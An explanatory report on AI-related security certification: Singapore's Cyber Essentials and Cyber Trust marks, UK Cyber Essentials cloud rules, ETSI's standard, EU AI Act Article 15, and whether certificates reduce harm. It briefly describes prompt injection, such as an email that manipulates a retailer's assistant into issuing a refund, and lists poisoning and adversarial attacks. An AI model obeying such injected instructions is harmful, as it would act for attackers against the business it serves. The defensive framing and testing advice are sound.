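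The backup clauses cover business-critical data and systems but don't mention an assistant's memory or system prompt, which the retailer needed to restore after the leak.

Some of the AI requirements are also easy to meet. Organisations must turn on audit logs for AI tools only "if such logging is supported", so an organisation whose tool doesn't support logging still passes. The response plan must include AI incidents, but CSA's one example is an employee who discloses sensitive information to an outside tool. A company could meet the requirement by copying that example, without planning for an attack on its own AI assistant.

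### An optional extra

An applicant chooses which of the four areas its certificate covers, and one is enough. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) seems to contradict this by calling the cloud and AI requirements added in the 2025 expansion "mandatory". CSA probably means that the requirements are mandatory once an organisation includes AI in its certificate, since it still funds AI as a separate option and one of its 13 approved certification companies is approved to assess only classical cybersecurity.

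The option is expensive for a small firm. *CSA SG Cyber Safe* gives 2025 prices from BSI Group, a certification company unrelated to the German agency with the same initials. If the accountancy firm has 20 computers, the basic certificate costs S$700, or S$350 after a government subsidy. Adding AI costs another S$700, or S$650 after the subsidy. The firm would pay S$1,000 instead of S$350, mostly for an assessment of 13 clauses.

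An enterprise could save money by leaving its AI systems out of scope and still call itself Cyber Essentials certified. A client who wants to know whether the certificate covers AI has to read its statement of scope, which must name the areas included. The statement may also limit the certificate to one business unit or office.

### Risk scenarios in the Cyber Trust mark

For Cyber Trust, an organisation assesses each of a list of risk scenarios against its own circumstances. In CSA's published AI example, an attacker exploits an insecure language model by injecting malicious prompts to manipulate its behaviour. In the retailer's case, this would be the email that triggers a refund. The retailer would have to decide how serious the risk was and how to treat it, which Cyber Essentials doesn't require.

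The organisation still supplies the estimates, and the retailer's were little more than guesses. An assessor can question the reasoning and check that a refund limit works, but knows no more than the retailer about how many fraudsters will write in.

The five tiers range from Supporter, which has 10 areas of security to cover, to Advocate, which has 22, according to an infographic from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Organisations use the risk assessment to choose a tier, so a buyer should ask a certified supplier which tier it holds and whether AI is in scope.

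Cyber Trust also costs far more. *S'pore cyber-related trust marks enhanced to meet emerging risks* (Boo, 2025) reported that the technology firm Ascent Solutions expected to spend about $10,000 on consultants and auditors to renew its mark. Grants had covered almost 70% of the cost the first time, but the firm would get no subsidy for the renewal.

### Who has a certificate

More than 500 organisations held at least the Cyber Essentials mark in April 2025 (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*). By early 2026, CSA put the number at more than 800. Neither figure shows how many certificates include AI.

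Some organisations will soon have no choice. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026) sets these deadlines for the Cyber Trust mark:

- By the end of 2026, companies licensed to do penetration testing or to monitor clients' security need Tier 3.
- By the end of 2026, auditors of critical infrastructure need the mark for the systems that support their own business.
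- By the end of 2027, owners of critical infrastructure need Tier 5 for their other business systems. The Cybersecurity Act already regulates the critical systems themselves.

The government will also require it of vendors that manage critical systems and sensitive government data, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore to update cybersecurity standards and vendor obligations amid AI-enabled threats*. The ministry's factsheet says the mark now covers AI, but not whether these organisations must include AI in their certificates. If they can leave it out, a power company could meet its deadline without an assessor examining its AI agents.

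### Hosted AI tools in the UK scheme

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is separate from Singapore's mark, although CSA lists it among its references. The UK scheme covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, access control and malware protection. In *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025), IASME, which manages the scheme, sets out the version that took effect in April 2026. IASME's summary of the changes does not mention AI.

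But the new version defines a cloud service for the first time, and organisations cannot exclude cloud services from scope if they host the organisation's data or services. A cloud service is scalable, runs on shared infrastructure and is available on demand over the internet. It also stores or processes data for the organisation, and users reach it through an account, such as one registered with a business email address. Most hosted AI tools seem to fit:

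| How the organisation uses AI | Is it a cloud service? |
|---|---|
| Staff log in to a chatbot with a work account and enter company data | Yes |
| Staff do the same with a personal account | Unclear, because the definition mentions only work credentials and business email addresses |
| Staff use a chatbot without logging in | Apparently not, because they have no account |
| The retailer's software calls a rented model | Probably, through the retailer's account with the supplier |
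| Hosted helpdesk software includes an AI feature | Yes, as part of the helpdesk service |
| The manufacturer runs a model on its own server | No, but the server is in scope if it connects to the internet |

Much shadow AI falls under the second and third rows. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot through a personal account creates a risk that the assessor may never hear about. Singapore's AI column is better here because its inventory must include any use of free public tools.

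The UK scheme is stricter about logins. An organisation now fails automatically if a cloud service offers multi-factor authentication and the organisation hasn't turned it on, even if the supplier charges extra for it. Singapore requires multi-factor authentication only for administrators of important systems, and its AI column adds nothing to that rule. The UK scheme therefore better protects an accountant's saved chatbot conversations if a criminal steals her password, although IASME did not write the rule with AI in mind.

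Neither scheme tests whether someone can manipulate an assistant through an email. A UK certificate is evidence that the retailer protected its account with the model's supplier, but not that the retailer limited what the assistant can do.

### No finished test for the European standard

Assessors may not have an agreed test for checking a company's claim to meet ETSI's standard. ETSI planned TS 104 216 to supply one. AI CERTs, which sells AI courses and certificates, describes the document as still being drafted. That is weak evidence of its current state, so a buyer should check the document's status before accepting a claim of conformity.

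Some provisions are easier to write such a test for than others. An assessor can confirm in minutes that a company has published a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Checking an inventory takes longer, because the assessor has to look for tools that are missing from it. The duty to "withstand" attacks is the hardest to test, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and how long they try. If the test requires only a document under each heading, the manufacturer could pass with a well-written threat assessment even if nobody has tested the model by attacking it.

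Until the test is finished, "conforms to EN 304 223" may mean only that a supplier has checked itself. A buyer can ask for a table that lists each provision, the evidence that it is met, who checked it, and when. Sotiropoulos designed the UK implementation guide partly to inform future certification programmes, so its worked scenarios could help the supplier fill in the table.

Other schemes for AI are equally young. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to reach Level 2 of its STAR for AI certification in November 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026, alongside a guide to testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation could help small firms that can't judge a tester's skill themselves, provided it requires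 testers to find real weaknesses and not just keep good records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, security is a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
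- adversarial examples or model evasion, in which someone designs an input to make the model fail
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model.

The list does not name prompt injection. An email containing injected instructions is arguably an input designed to make the model fail, and the general duty to resist manipulation covers it anyway. But a supplier that treated the list as complete could focus mostly on training data.

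High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, or AI for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The recruitment system that scores CVs is high-risk, and so is a model an insurer uses to price individuals' life or health cover. An assistant that answers routine questions about insurance policies probably isn't. The Act expressly excludes financial fraud detection from its rule on credit scoring.

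Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that buys a CV-scoring system is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. But if the employer adapts a general chatbot to score CVs, it can become the provider, with the full set of duties.

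As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and EU lawmakers negotiated the change in 2026. A supplier should take its deadline from the amended Act, because many older guides give the original dates.

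Under the AI Act, a system is legally presumed to comply with Article 15 if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, which the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Meeting ETSI's standard does not create this presumption. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act. Adopting ETSI's text as a national standard, as Slovenia has done, gives it no special status under the Act.

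The relevant draft is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity for AI systems. It was sent to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. Publication is planned for January 2027, and its listing still shows it as not harmonised. A company can use ETSI's standard now to organise its work and should be able to reuse much of the evidence, but it will still have to show separately how that evidence meets Article 15.

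### Whether certificates reduce harm

The best-known figure comes from *Cybercrime*, a UK minister's written answer to Parliament, which says organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance than those without it (Narayan, 2025). According to Westminster Brief, a government speaker had put the figure at 80% in May 2025. Neither statement explains how the comparison was made or why the figure changed.

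The main difficulty is that organisations choose whether to apply. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 5% chance, and the certificate itself does nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates are:

certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

Certified firms would be 63% less likely to claim, even though the certificate had prevented nothing. With these claim rates, this kind of selection could produce a gap of at most 80%, if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, so it could not produce a 92% gap. The UK figure may therefore include a real benefit, but nobody can tell how large without knowing how the two groups differed before certification.

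Insurance claims are also an incomplete measure of harm. A firm may not claim for a loss smaller than its excess, or may not notice that someone has copied its data. Narayan acknowledges that the government knows which organisations are certified but has no data on whether they reported incidents in the past year. The UK had 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, 18% more than a year earlier, so a study matching them against incident reports would be valuable.

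Insurers may give certified firms a discount whichever explanation is right. If careful firms are more likely to apply, insurers can use the certificate to find good customers even if it doesn't make them any safer. In Singapore, holders of either mark can get reduced rates from some insurers. For a company deciding whether to apply, the security benefit depends on what it would change as a result. If the accountancy firm turns on multi-factor authentication and finds six unapproved AI tools while preparing, it gains something that a firm that had already done both would not.

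Singapore's new deadlines could provide better evidence because they require some companies to get the Cyber Trust mark, however careful those companies already are. CSA could compare these companies' incidents before and after certification with those of similar firms that have no deadline. It could also offer a larger AI subsidy to a randomly chosen half of a group of small firms and count incidents in both halves.

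The evidence for AI is even thinner. None of the insurance figures separates attacks on AI systems from other incidents, and the first certificates with AI clauses date only from 2025. CSA gives no figures on incidents among certified organisations. An inventory of AI tools or stronger logins should bring some benefit, since these also work for other software, but no published result shows that an AI certificate makes prompt injection less likely to succeed.

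### A short list that firms will use

CSA deliberately kept the Cyber Essentials mark short, citing the 80/20 rule, the idea that a few measures often bring most of the benefit. The mark is meant to protect against common attacks rather than ones tailored to a victim. Tan says businesses told the government that small firms found cybersecurity difficult to implement.

This is a strong argument, because a baseline protects only the firms that adopt it. Suppose a short list prevents 40% of a firm's expected losses and half of small firms adopt it, while a thorough one prevents 80% but only a tenth adopt it. If the firms face similar risks, the short list prevents 20% of small firms' total expected losses and the thorough one 8%. Price matters for the same reason, and charging the accountancy firm almost three times as much to include AI works against the wide adoption that a short list is meant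 to achieve.

The objection is that customers see the certification mark but not the list of what was checked. Someone who knows that the retailer uses an AI assistant may take a certificate "including AI security" to mean that an expert tried to manipulate the assistant, when the assessor may only have read an inventory, a staff policy and a response plan. If customers then send the assistant more sensitive information, or a larger company gives the retailer access to its systems, the certificate could increase the harm from a later attack.

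CSA could reduce this danger without making the list much longer. It could change "employees" to "employees and AI tools" in the clause on least privilege, which would then cover the assistant that can search every customer's record. The certificate could state on its front page whether AI was in scope and whether anyone tested the systems or only reviewed documents.

The retailer doesn't have to wait for that. When a business customer asks for proof, it can send the certificate with a one-page statement of what its assistant can read and do, which model version it uses, and when someone last tested it with attacks. The statement should also include the number of attempts and how many succeeded. A retailer that reports three successes in 300 attempts, and explains how it limited the damage, gives its customer more useful evidence than the certificate alone.
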